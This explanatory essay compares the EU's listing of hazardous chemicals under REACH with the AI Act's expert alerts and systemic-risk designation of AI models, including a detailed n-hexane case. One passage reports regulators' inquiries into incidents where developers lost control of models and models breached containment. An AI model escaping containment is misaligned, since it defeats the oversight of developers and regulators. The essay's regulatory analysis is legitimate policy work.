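# Expert-triggered designation of dangerous AI models, compared with the EU's listing of hazardous chemicals

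## How Europe lists hazardous chemicals and flags risky AI models

REACH is the European Union's main law on chemicals. The name stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, and its formal title is Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006. Under REACH, a government can propose a chemical as a "substance of very high concern" (SVHC). If the proposal succeeds, the chemical goes on a public list and the companies that supply it take on new duties.

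The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a roughly similar procedure. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a "qualified alert" about an AI model. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it as presenting "systemic risk", which brings its developer under stricter rules. For chemicals, the equivalent step is usually called listing. In both procedures, someone outside the company singles out one product on scientific grounds, and legal consequences can follow.

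### Chemicals under REACH

The EU adopted REACH in December 2006. Under the laws it replaced, public authorities did most of the work of showing that a chemical already on sale was dangerous, and they had little data on many of those chemicals. REACH moved that work to industry. Article 1 of REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), makes manufacturers, importers and "downstream users" (businesses that use chemicals in their own work) responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm health or the environment. It also invokes the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act on serious signs of danger before the science is settled. The article's aims also include free trade in chemicals across the EU, competitiveness and innovation.

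A company's basic duty is to register each substance it makes or imports in amounts of a tonne or more a year, by filing information on it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. Larger volumes require more data, and separate annexes set the standard information for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". Polymers are exempt from registration, the law does not cover radioactive substances, and the rules on registration and authorisation do not apply to a substance to the extent that it is used in medicines or food.

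Registration is not approval. A company can register a substance that causes cancer and go on selling it, provided that its file is complete and no other rule forbids the sale. The SVHC procedure exists to pick out the worst substances for closer control. Article 57 of REACH defines them, and DGUV, the umbrella body for statutory accident insurance in Germany, sorts the hazards into four groups:

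- substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, in the two categories with the strongest evidence (1A and 1B)
- substances that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic
- substances that persist and build up to an extreme degree
- substances outside those groups for which there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects of equally high concern

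The last ground on that list, "equivalent level of concern", matters most for a comparison with AI because it lets authorities act on a hazard that the legislators did not name. Article 57(f) of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* requires "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" on people or the environment, and authorities must make the case one substance at a time. The law's leading example is chemicals that disrupt hormones.

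On 4 February 2026 ECHA added n-hexane, a chemical found in coatings and cleaning agents, to its Candidate List because repeated exposure to it damages particular organs. Article 57 does not name that kind of harm, so ECHA listed the chemical on the ground of equivalent concern. The same day, it added a fluorinated relative of bisphenol A and its salts for harm to reproduction, which the article does name. The two additions brought the list to 253 entries, according to EMSNow's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement. The list covers more than 253 chemicals because some entries are for whole groups.

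A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, proposes a substance for listing by preparing an Annex XV dossier, a technical file that sets out the evidence. A contested proposal goes to ECHA's Member State Committee, whose members are appointed by national governments. If the committee cannot agree unanimously, the Commission decides. If the proposal succeeds, the substance joins the Candidate List. Its suppliers must then give customers information on safe use, but nobody has to stop using it.

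Substances on the Candidate List are candidates for the Authorisation List, Annex XIV of REACH. The move is not automatic, and a substance can stay a candidate for years. Once a substance is on the Authorisation List, companies may not use it after a set date unless they apply for and receive the Commission's permission. Under Article 55 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, the purpose is to keep the EU's internal market working while ensuring proper control of the risks from these substances.

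ECHA also has a Committee for Risk Assessment and a Committee for Socio-economic Analysis, according to a 2026 document of the Council of the European Union, where national governments meet to make EU law. Both committees give opinions on proposed restrictions, the REACH measures that ban or limit a chemical across the EU, but neither decides whether a substance is an SVHC. The legislators therefore had a scientific committee available when they wrote the law, but still gave the listing decision to government appointees.

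### General-purpose AI models under the AI Act

The AI Act covers many uses of AI, but the part that concerns the scientific panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into many products.

The Act sorts these models into two tiers. Every provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must generally document its model and inform the firms that build on it. The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

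A model can enter the upper tier in two ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in its training, passes 10^25. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users. This second route resembles the "equivalent level of concern" provision in REACH, since both laws define a standard case and allow for others that are as serious.

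The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the scientific panel advises it. Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its working rules. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose 60 experts, the most the rules allow.

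They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the others come from independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium the vice-chair. The members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist. Industry is represented in a separate Advisory Forum, appointed by the Commission on the same day, which gives broader advice on the Act.

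Much of the panel's work is advising officials. It helps the AI Office develop benchmarks and other tools for measuring what models can do, gives opinions on which tier a model belongs in, and supports national authorities that ask for help. Unlike these tasks, a qualified alert does not require a request. Under the European Commission's rules, members may decide to prepare one at any time, but a majority of the panel must agree to send it.

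According to Recital 163 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the systemic-risk tier before it issues an alert. The alert may then lead to follow-up such as an investigation. Since outside scientists seldom have a company's internal records, the recital adds that the panel should be able to ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a provider.

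So far the panel has worked through the AI Office's channels. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, to plan its early work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), mentions no qualified alert.

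### The two procedures side by side

| | Chemicals: SVHC listing under REACH | AI models: qualified alert and designation under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request | The scientific panel, by sending an alert; the Commission can also act without one |
| Who decides | In contested cases the Member State Committee, whose members governments appoint; the Commission if the committee cannot agree | The Commission |
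| Test applied | The substance has a hazard named in Article 57, or one of equivalent concern | For an alert, reason to suspect a concrete EU-level risk or a match with the systemic-risk criteria; for designation, the criteria themselves |
| Immediate effect | Suppliers must pass on safety information; use of the substance remains legal | An alert alone places no new duty on the provider, but the Commission may request information, evaluate the model or designate it; designation brings the upper-tier duties |

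Under REACH, governments nominate substances, and their appointees settle contested cases. The AI Act lets a panel of scientists who take no instructions from any government start the procedure, but only the Commission can place a model in the upper tier, even when the panel is unanimous.

A qualified alert is therefore much closer to an Annex XV dossier than to an entry on the Candidate List. Like the dossier, it is a request, backed by evidence, for another body to act. A Candidate List entry is a legal decision that creates duties at once, and its proper counterpart is the Commission's designation of a model.

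The two systems are even less alike when the panel warns of a concrete risk. Such an alert could concern a model already in the upper tier, so it would serve to start an investigation, not to designate the model. REACH handles that kind of problem outside the SVHC procedure, through "substance evaluation", in which a national authority examines a registered chemical and the companies concerned can be required to provide more information. Only an alert that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria is comparable to nominating a chemical for listing.

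REACH is almost twenty years old and its list has 253 entries, so anyone can check how its procedure works under pressure from governments and companies. Because the AI panel has existed for only six months, most of the comparison on the AI side has to rest on the wording of the law.

### Where the comparison comes from

Writers on AI policy looked to chemicals law before the AI Act existed. In the blog essay *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) explored the idea as a thought experiment, not a detailed proposal. Dodds was drawn to registration. Under the rule of "no data, no market", companies pay for the evidence that their products are safe, and those that register the same substance share test results, which reduces animal testing and saves money. Dodds asked whether makers of certain AI systems, such as facial recognition and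 autonomous vehicles, could also register them, test them by agreed methods and share data.

Dodds also saw where the analogy might fail. Data for training an AI system often raise privacy problems that test results on a solvent do not. Pooling data works best where systems need similar data, and there may be few such systems. A society might also prefer to ban some uses of AI rather than register them.

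Four years later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep a central database of the most advanced models, recording details such as their size, training compute and safety test results. The paper discusses REACH in one paragraph, alongside other precedents such as the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of drugs and medical devices and US licensing records for nuclear material. It notes that REACH requires special authorisation for substances of high concern, but the proposed registry would have no licensing requirement. Developers would mostly report information they already have.

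Both works borrow the part of REACH in which companies report on their own products. Neither compares the listing of a substance of very high concern (SVHC) with an alert from an expert panel, so that comparison needs its own justification.

*Recital 163* explains the purpose of the panel's qualified alerts without mentioning REACH, and the recitals of the 2025 implementing regulation do not mention it either. Negotiators could still have borrowed the design without saying so in the final text. But since these texts do not document a link, the comparison has to rest on how the two procedures work.

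## Who can put forward a substance or a model

Outsiders such as scientists and campaign groups cannot nominate a chemical themselves, so they need to persuade one government to do it. If they are worried about an AI model, they need to persuade either 31 of the panel's 60 experts or the Commission, which can act without the panel.

### Nominating a chemical

Only a Member State's REACH authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can file an Annex XV dossier, according to ECHA's manual for the procedure, *Identification of Substances of Very High Concern* (2023). ECHA holds the registration files for the whole European market but cannot file a dossier until the Commission asks. It can, however, propose restrictions on its own initiative in certain circumstances.

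A government normally announces its plan in ECHA's public registry of intentions before filing a proposal. ECHA's *Speeding up the identification of chemicals of concern* (2023) explains that the registry is one of the places where companies and campaign groups learn that a substance is being considered for regulation. The notice gives them time to gather evidence for the later public consultation.

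The government then sends ECHA a draft dossier. ECHA's specialists check that it identifies the substance correctly and contains the information the law requires, a step called the accordance check. They cannot use this check to block a nomination. If they find gaps, the government chooses whether to revise the dossier or proceed with it unchanged. Within 30 days of receiving the final version, ECHA opens it to comments from other governments and anyone else with an interest.

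Outsiders' only formal role is to comment once an authority has nominated a substance. Their comments can add evidence on the hazard or on safer alternatives. If there are relevant comments, the proposal goes to the Member State Committee; otherwise, the substance goes onto the Candidate List without a committee decision.

Few governments use the right. A chart in ECHA's 2023 report shows SVHC dossiers from thirteen countries, and from ECHA itself, between 2008 and 2022. Eleven of the thirteen are current EU members, so sixteen of today's 27 members do not appear. The other two are the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU, and Norway, which applies REACH without being a member. Preparing a dossier takes specialist staff, and a government without them can wait for a better-equipped country to file.

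### How authorities choose what to nominate

Most of the selection happens before anyone files a dossier. In early 2013 the Member States, the Commission and ECHA agreed on the SVHC Roadmap, a plan to put all "relevant currently known" SVHCs on the Candidate List by 2020. "Known" meant that authorities had already established the substance's hazard. "Relevant" meant, roughly, that companies had registered the substance for uses that the authorisation rules could cover. The plan therefore excluded unregistered substances and those used only as intermediates, which manufacturers convert into other substances.

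ECHA's *Authorities to focus on substances of potential concern* (2018) describes the sorting. Each year ECHA searched its full database automatically for signs of serious hazard. Over four years it passed about 1,200 substances to national authorities, whose staff examined 767 by hand. For 51% of these, the authorities decided they needed more data to confirm the hazard. Only 15% were ready for a regulatory step, such as an official hazard classification or an analysis of which legal tool to use.

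That last step is the regulatory management option analysis (RMOA), a voluntary study in which an authority asks whether a substance needs further regulation and, if so, which measure would suit it best. The authority shares the study early so that other authorities can object or add information before there is a formal proposal. Authorities developed the practice in 2009, and every SVHC dossier filed from 2015 to 2017 followed an RMOA. By the end of 2017, they had finished 98 RMOAs. They recommended SVHC listing in 33, all of which led to a dossier, and no further action in 26.

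Tetrafluoroethylene, the building block of Teflon, is an example of this sequence. Companies had themselves classified it as a probable carcinogen in their joint registration. ECHA put it forward for screening in 2016, and Ireland examined it and concluded that it needed an official EU classification. In March 2017 it appeared in ECHA's public activities tool, which tracks this early work. In December Ireland announced that it would prepare a proposal for classification rather than SVHC listing, though the classification would provide one of the grounds for listing.

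ECHA also checked what had happened to 1,699 substances that were known or suspected to have SVHC properties:

| Position in ECHA's 2018 analysis | Number of substances |
|---|---:|
| Regulated, or formally proposed for regulation | 262 |
| Under scrutiny | 427 |
| Assessed and not a current priority | 127 |
| Not a current priority because exposure seemed unlikely | 870 |
| Possibly in need of further scrutiny | 13 |

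Of the 262 in the first row, 154 were on the Candidate List. Most of the 870 were chemicals no company had registered, so setting them aside did little harm, and ECHA committed to reconsidering any that were later registered.

No government has to nominate a substance just because it meets the test in Article 57. The EU officially classifies quinoline as a carcinogen, for example, and it meets the legal definition of an SVHC. An RMOA nevertheless advised against further action because a small number of industrial sites used it in modest amounts, and other laws already protected their workers.

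The sorting continued on a larger scale after the Roadmap. Between 2019 and 2022 ECHA assessed around 5,000 substances in groups of structurally similar chemicals, partly to stop companies from replacing a listed chemical with a similar one that is just as harmful. It concluded that about 60% needed no further regulation and that nearly 30% might eventually need some, in most cases after more testing. It had too little data to judge the remaining 10%. The Candidate List grew by only five entries in 2022.

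A system that screens thousands of substances and lists a handful may be efficient, but it may also be too cautious. ECHA itself raised the possibility of too much caution in 2018, when it suggested that authorities might have to bring forward cases whose outcome was less certain. Waiting for more data can take years, and a company can go on selling the substance in the meantime.

### Campaign groups and the SIN List

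Campaign groups cannot nominate a chemical, so some publish their own lists. The best known is the SIN ("Substitute It Now") List, which the Swedish non-profit ChemSec maintains. It contains chemicals that ChemSec judges already meet the SVHC criteria, and is mainly meant to persuade companies to stop using them.

The SIN List also feeds into the official system. Since 2012, ECHA and the Member States have regularly screened the suspected hormone disruptors on it. In its analysis of 1,699 substances, ECHA took 84 of the 377 known or suspected hormone disruptors from the SIN List and the other 293 from a Commission list. The SIN List also supplied 26 of the 250 substances suspected of persisting and building up in living things. ChemSec's suggestions went through the same sorting as the official ones, but the analysis reports results by hazard, not by source, so it doesn't show how many of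 ChemSec's suggestions ended in a listing.

ChemSec's influence depends on officials being willing to read its list. They have good reason to read it, because it gives them free research on substances they might have missed. But ChemSec cannot demand a dossier, and if every government decides against filing one, the substance is not considered for listing.

Scientists have somewhat more influence when governments ask for their advice. Two expert groups, one on persistent chemicals and one on hormone disruptors, advise authorities on which tests to order and how to interpret the results. By 2018, every substance that governments had proposed for listing on those grounds had first gone through one of the groups. Their advice is informal, though, and governments still decide whether to file a proposal.

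### How a model comes forward

A model can be put forward under the AI Act in several ways, and the most routine one starts with the company. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the "high impact capabilities" condition, or of learning that it will. Since the law ties that condition to training compute, a developer can usually tell while planning the training run that its model will meet it. Under REACH, a chemical company must report the hazards of its substance, as the makers of tetrafluoroethylene did, but it does not have to put the substance forward as an SVHC.

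Self-notification works only if companies report honestly and measure correctly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. The signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

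The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, without a notification or an alert. This power is more direct than the one it has under REACH, where it must ask ECHA for a dossier. In practice, staffing limits how much the Commission can use it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

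Article 89 gives a narrower right to "downstream providers", the firms that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. They can file a complaint that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint has to describe the facts, identify the legal provisions at issue and explain why the firm believes there was a breach. A complaint is not a request for designation, but it can bring a model to the AI Office's attention. For example, a downstream firm could complain that a developer failed to notify a model above the compute threshold.

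Few such complaints seem likely, because a firm whose product runs on someone else's model has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the model's provider. Researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users do not have this right unless they supply an AI system of their own. A university might qualify by putting a tool built on the model onto the market, but that is an indirect route for a scientist who wants to report a danger.

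The last route is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members" to send one, so the threshold depends on the size of the panel, not on how many members vote. A panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour, and abstaining or failing to answer has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members take part, more than three-quarters of them have to agree.

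The panel's rules of procedure could soften this. The regulation requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Members who did not respond would then help an alert pass. It is unclear whether silence could count towards a majority of all members, and a provider could contest an alert on that ground. The secretariat proposes the rules, and the panel adopts them with its agreement. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, so the office that receives the alerts has a say in the rules for voting on them.

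National governments, which dominate the chemical procedure, have no right to nominate a model. Their market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can ask the AI Office for help from the panel's experts. The AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. An expert who finds a problem during that work could start preparing an alert, but would need 30 colleagues to agree.

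### Reaching the panel from outside

A scientist who is not on the panel has no official way to send it a warning. The regulation provides for a secure channel, but it carries alerts from the panel to the AI Office. Panel members have a duty to answer the chair and the secretariat, but not the public.

Outsiders can write to a panel member. The Commission has to publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, so a researcher who has found a dangerous capability can look for someone with the right expertise. That member can take up the matter without anyone's permission. The work would be unpaid, since the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. To get a company's internal records through the AI Office, the member would need the support of a third of the panel.

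Members can also raise concerns more publicly, through a hearing. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one at which outsiders present evidence, but the chair is free to refuse. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so three members who cannot persuade 28 others to back an alert could still get a concern onto the public record.

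Informal contact may matter more in practice. The panel's chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum, which includes campaign groups and companies, on 16 November 2026 to discuss how the two bodies could work together. A week later, the AI Office invited panel members to suggest topics for future work, according to the European Commission. A member can raise an outsider's concern this way without a vote, but the AI Office then helps decide whether the panel pursues it.

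Other outsiders bypass the panel. The signatories of the open letter, who included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the heads of government in the European Council for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Like ChemSec, they were trying to persuade people with more power than they had, but heads of government cannot issue an alert or designate a model.

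### One government or 31 experts

An alert from the AI panel needs far more votes than a proposal to list a chemical in the EU. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the EU's 27 governments has a 5% chance of proposing a particular chemical, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%. If each of the 60 experts has a 40% chance of supporting a particular alert, the chance that 31 or more support it is under 5%, even though each expert is eight times as likely to agree as each government.

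The real gap is probably smaller. Experts read the same evidence and argue with one another, so they would tend to vote alike, and a strong case could persuade most of the panel at once. Under the EU's chemical rules, many governments never file. If only the eleven current members that had filed by the end of 2022 are realistically likely to do so, the 75% chance falls to about 43%.

A government that nominates a chemical must also commit staff to a long technical file and may face complaints from its own manufacturers. A panel member who supports an alert only has to vote for it, and the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, which takes less evidence than a dossier. When most specialists already recognise a danger, 31 scientists may be easier to convince than one ministry that wants to protect its country's industry.

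The majority rule most hinders early or disputed warnings. Sweden nominated hexamethylene diacrylate, a chemical that can cause skin allergies, as a substance of very high concern. No substance had ever been listed for causing skin allergies, and in two rounds of joint screening the authorities had shortlisted 41 substances solely as skin allergens without proposing any of them for listing on that basis. The Member State Committee could not agree unanimously on Sweden's proposal, so it went to the Commission. Sweden did not need the others to agree with it to get a formal hearing, whereas a minority of the AI panel, even if it has 30 members, cannot get one for an alert.

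The Commission justifies the rule on the grounds that an alert can have serious implications for the company concerned. The rule could also protect a small AI Office from separate warnings by 60 people, and an alert backed by 31 of them is harder to ignore. Under REACH, every government can nominate a substance alone, yet the Candidate List reached only 224 entries in its first fifteen years, which suggests that the fear of a flood is easy to overstate. But the work of writing a dossier helped to keep that number down, as did the voluntary screening beforehand. An alert takes less work, so letting single members send one could well bring in more weak cases than there have been under REACH. That is an argument for some threshold, though not necessarily one as high as half the panel.

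## What must be shown to list a chemical

How much work a dossier takes depends on the legal ground the government chooses. If the EU already classifies a substance as a carcinogen, the government can cite that classification as its scientific case. If Article 57 does not name the hazard, the government has to prove the harm and then argue that it is as serious as the harms the article names.

### The grounds in Article 57

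The first three grounds cover substances that cause cancer (carcinogens), cause heritable damage to the DNA of egg or sperm cells (mutagens), or harm fertility or the unborn child (reproductive toxicants). REACH defines these using the criteria in the CLP Regulation, which governs how companies classify, label and package chemicals. CLP grades each hazard by the strength of the evidence. Category 1A is for effects known largely from human evidence, Category 1B is for effects presumed largely from animal tests, and Category 2 is for effects that scientists only suspect.

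Article 57's ground for reproductive toxicants covers only substances in categories 1A and 1B. The EU classifies n-hexane, a solvent added to the Candidate List in February 2026, in category 2 for harm to fertility, so supporters of listing it could not use that ground.

Annex XIII of REACH sets the criteria for the next two grounds, which concern chemicals that stay in the environment. A persistent substance breaks down slowly. Chemists measure this by its half-life, the time half of the substance takes to degrade in water, sediment or soil. If the half-life is 100 days, about 8% of a spill remains after a year. A bioaccumulative substance builds up in living things. Chemists usually measure this by dividing its concentration in a fish by its concentration in the surrounding water.

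A substance is "PBT" if it meets the criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity. The "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" (vPvB) ground has stricter limits for the first two properties but requires no proof of toxicity. This is a precaution, because a vPvB chemical that later proves harmful would be hard to remove from rivers and food chains.

Under the last ground, equivalent level of concern (Article 57(f)), an authority must produce scientific evidence of probable serious effects and show that these effects cause as much concern as the hazards in the other grounds. By the time of ECHA's *Guidance on the preparation of an Annex XV dossier* (2018), the agency had accepted at least four kinds of hazard on this ground: allergy of the airways, organ damage after repeated exposure, hormone disruption in people, and hormone disruption in wildlife.

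REACH does not explain how to compare nerve damage, for example, with cancer. In 2012 two German government institutes held a workshop on the question, where participants suggested looking at the seriousness of the effect, the strength of the evidence, its relevance to humans and the substance's potency. Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger (2015), in *Identification of Substances of Very High Concern (SVHC)*, developed the idea for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They compared substances that damage the nervous or immune system with carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants on six factors:

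- how serious the effects are
- whether they are irreversible
- whether they appear only after a delay
- how far they reduce a person's quality of life
- what they cost society
- whether scientists can work out a safe concentration

Delay matters because exposure can go on for years before anyone notices the harm. It also matters whether a safe concentration exists, because employers can in principle keep workers below it. Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger concluded that some nerve and immune toxicants could qualify, but that authorities would have to justify each one separately. They did not weight the factors or set a passing score, so two careful assessors could agree on the facts about a substance and still disagree about whether to list it.

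### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the harm a substance can do, and risk is how likely that harm is, given how much of the substance people or wildlife encounter. A sealed drum of n-hexane is as hazardous as an open one but poses much less risk.

Toxicologists often express risk as a ratio:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ derived no-effect level

The derived no-effect level is the exposure below which no harm is expected, so a ratio above 1 is a warning. *Risk Management Option Analysis Conclusion Document n-Hexane in consumer products* (2024), from Germany's competent authority (the national body that handles REACH), reports such a calculation. The products, mostly for do-it-yourself work, usually contained between 0.1% and 3% n-hexane. The authority modelled one product to represent adhesives, lacquers and primers, using realistic but cautious assumptions about how often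 and in what amounts people use them indoors. The ratio for nerve damage was above 1. Both the exposure estimate and the no-effect level were uncertain, but the authority could not rule out a real danger to consumers.

The authority thought this result could justify a restriction. It separately considered n-hexane a possible SVHC because of the severity of the nerve damage. Identifying a substance as an SVHC does not require showing that a ratio exceeds 1, or even that people are using the substance unsafely.

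Leaving exposure out at this stage makes sense. A substance's hazard is the same everywhere, but exposure to it varies between workshops and changes whenever a company launches a product. Companies also hold much of the information about exposure. Listing does not ban anything, so authorities can examine uses later, when they choose which candidates to move to the Authorisation List.

The drawback is that a listing covers careful users along with careless ones. The Hydrocarbon Solvents Producers Association (HSPA) made this complaint when n-hexane came up for listing. It warned that customers often reject legal products that contain a substance of very high concern (SVHC), according to *SVHC consultation on n-hexane* (2025), a briefing from Afera, the European adhesive tape association.

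Exposure still affects the outcome indirectly. Governments consider it when they decide which chemicals to nominate, as they did when they chose not to nominate quinoline. Listing under Article 57(f) also involves exposure in part, because it raises the question of a safe concentration.

### What goes into a dossier

An Annex XV dossier has two parts. Part I identifies the substance and argues that it meets one of the grounds. Part II covers the volumes on the market, the uses, the exposure and the possible alternatives. Only Part I matters for identification. ECHA uses Part II later, when it decides which listed substances should go to the Authorisation List first.

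ECHA asks authorities to collect the relevant information, assess it, compare it with the legal criteria, draw a conclusion and document each step. For a carcinogen, mutagen or reproductive toxicant in category 1A or 1B, Part I of the dossier can simply cite the substance's entry in the CLP Regulation, because the EU has already reached a conclusion on the science. Such a dossier can be very short. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Proposal for identification of a substance of very high concern* (2019) is 14 pages long and covers 2-methoxyethyl acetate, a solvent that harms reproduction. For the other grounds, the dossier must set out in full how the substance meets the criteria.

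If CLP has criteria for a hazard but the EU has not yet classified the substance for that hazard, ECHA strongly recommends getting the classification first. Most of the scientific argument then takes place in that earlier procedure, in which ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment reviews the studies.

The data come from three main places. Companies' registration files are the main source for Part II and also contain test results on hazards. Published research adds studies that no company commissioned, such as medical surveys of factory workers. Regulators can order companies to fill any remaining gaps, for instance during a substance evaluation. Germany began one for n-hexane in 2012, and ECHA lists nerve damage, widespread use and large total tonnage among the initial concerns.

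Studies often conflict, so assessors use a "weight of evidence" approach instead of counting the studies on each side. They consider how well researchers carried out each study, whether independent results agree, whether something else could explain the effect, and whether results in animals are likely to apply to humans.

The dossier can change after publication. ECHA turns Part I into a draft "support document", and the government that filed the proposal must answer comments and revise the draft to take account of them. The final version is the published scientific justification for the listing.

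### n-hexane: the evidence from workers

n-Hexane is a common solvent in glues, and food companies use hexane to extract vegetable oil. People who breathe in enough of it over months can develop polyneuropathy, damage to many nerves at once, which often begins with numbness and weakness in the limbs.

The main scientific review took place at the classification stage. In December 2021 Germany proposed moving n-hexane from category 2 to category 1 for organ damage after repeated exposure and naming the nervous system as the system affected. The Committee for Risk Assessment agreed by consensus a year later, in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of n-hexane* (2022).

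The human evidence consisted of four cohort studies, three case-control studies and nine medical surveys or case reports, nearly all of them on people exposed at work. The committee relied most heavily on a 1986 study by Wang and colleagues of 59 workers who made trial prints (press proofs) in 16 factories. Their cleaning solvents contained 10% to 65% n-hexane. Nerve damage was more common where the solvents contained more n-hexane and where its concentration in the air exceeded 100 parts per million (ppm). After the factories stopped using n-hexane and improved their ventilation, the workers who returned got better and no new cases appeared. No other chemical known to cause polyneuropathy was present in significant amounts.

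The rise with dose made coincidence unlikely, the recovery suggested that removing the cause had removed the effect, and the lack of other nerve poisons ruled out the most obvious alternative.

Two later studies also linked n-hexane to nerve damage. Huang and colleagues (1991) examined 44 workers at a factory that made balls and found that polyneuropathy was more common among those with higher exposure. The factory had no cases before it started using n-hexane, and none after new ventilation brought the level below 15 ppm. Chang and colleagues (1993) examined 56 workers at an offset printing factory, where machine operators breathed air containing 80 to 210 ppm of n-hexane. Twenty workers had symptoms of nerve damage and another 26 had damage that showed up only in tests, together 82% of those examined.

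Some of the other studies were weaker because factory workers often breathe several solvents at once. The main concern was methyl n-butyl ketone, which the body converts into 2,5-hexanedione, the same toxic product it makes from n-hexane. Governa and colleagues (1987) had found that shoe workers with more 2,5-hexanedione in their urine had worse nerve test results, but the urine test alone could not show which solvent was responsible. ECHA's committee identified three studies in which other solvents might have affected the results and five in which this was unlikely. The five included the studies by Wang, Huang and Chang, so the case did not depend on the other three.

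### When animals and humans disagree

The animal evidence alone did not support putting n-hexane in category 1, the stricter classification. Rats and mice developed similar nerve damage, including paralysed hind legs, but only at 500 ppm or more. The CLP guidance value for category 1 is 0.2 milligrams per litre of air in a 90-day study. The lowest concentration at which the animals showed harm was 1.76 milligrams per litre, almost nine times that value.

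ECHA's committee put the human evidence first partly because the CLP rules give positive human data priority over animal data. It also thought people might be more sensitive to n-hexane than rodents are. Humans turn n-hexane mainly into the toxic 2,5-hexanedione, while animals turn more of it into 2-hexanol. Humans also have longer nerves, and the damage starts in the longest ones. The animal results were less reassuring than they looked, because there were no valid tests under current guidelines at concentrations below 500 ppm.

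### The objections

According to ECHA's *Response to comments document (RCOM)* (2022), HSPA did not dispute that n-hexane damages nerves and agreed "in principle" with the new classification, but it disagreed with the proposed concentration limit for mixtures. Under the old rules, a mixture counted as harmful to organs if it contained at least 5% n-hexane. Germany proposed the standard limits, which start at 1%. HSPA wanted to keep the 5% threshold because companies had built decades of products and processes around it. It argued that the human studies showed no nerve damage from solvents containing less than 10% n-hexane, and that air concentrations of about 40 to 85 ppm had no effect.

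The committee rejected this because the producers were arguing about risk. Their data described particular workplaces and could not prove that a mixture with 1% to 10% n-hexane was harmless in every situation. A product might also contain another solvent that worsens the damage. The rules allow a special limit only for substances that are unusually potent in animal tests, which n-hexane is not. The producers also had little evidence on weaker mixtures, because the solvents in Wang's factories had contained at least 10%.

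Other commenters wanted a stricter result. A French company that uses solvents argued that n-hexane should be in category 1A for harm to fertility and was a suspected hormone disruptor. If the EU had accepted the fertility claim, n-hexane would have qualified under Article 57(c) with no need to argue equivalence. Germany replied that its proposal did not cover reproductive toxicity, and the committee only noted the comment. Whoever writes the proposal therefore largely decides which hazards the committee considers.

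### From nerve damage to equivalent concern

The classification established that n-hexane damages the human nervous system but did not show that this damage was as worrying as cancer. Slovenia took up that question in the SVHC dossier, which ECHA opened for comment on 1 September 2025.

In public, HSPA mostly argued about the consequences of listing. It said the proposal focused on consumer products but would also affect industrial cleaning, adhesives and oil extraction. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect whether n-hexane meets Article 57. A consortium of solvent companies also organised its participation before the Member State Committee met in December, "to ensure the scientific basis of the discussion", according to ESIG's *Sector news* (2025), a solvent industry newsletter. At least one comment must have been relevant to the legal test, because the proposal would otherwise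 have skipped the committee, as the proposal for bisphenol AF did.

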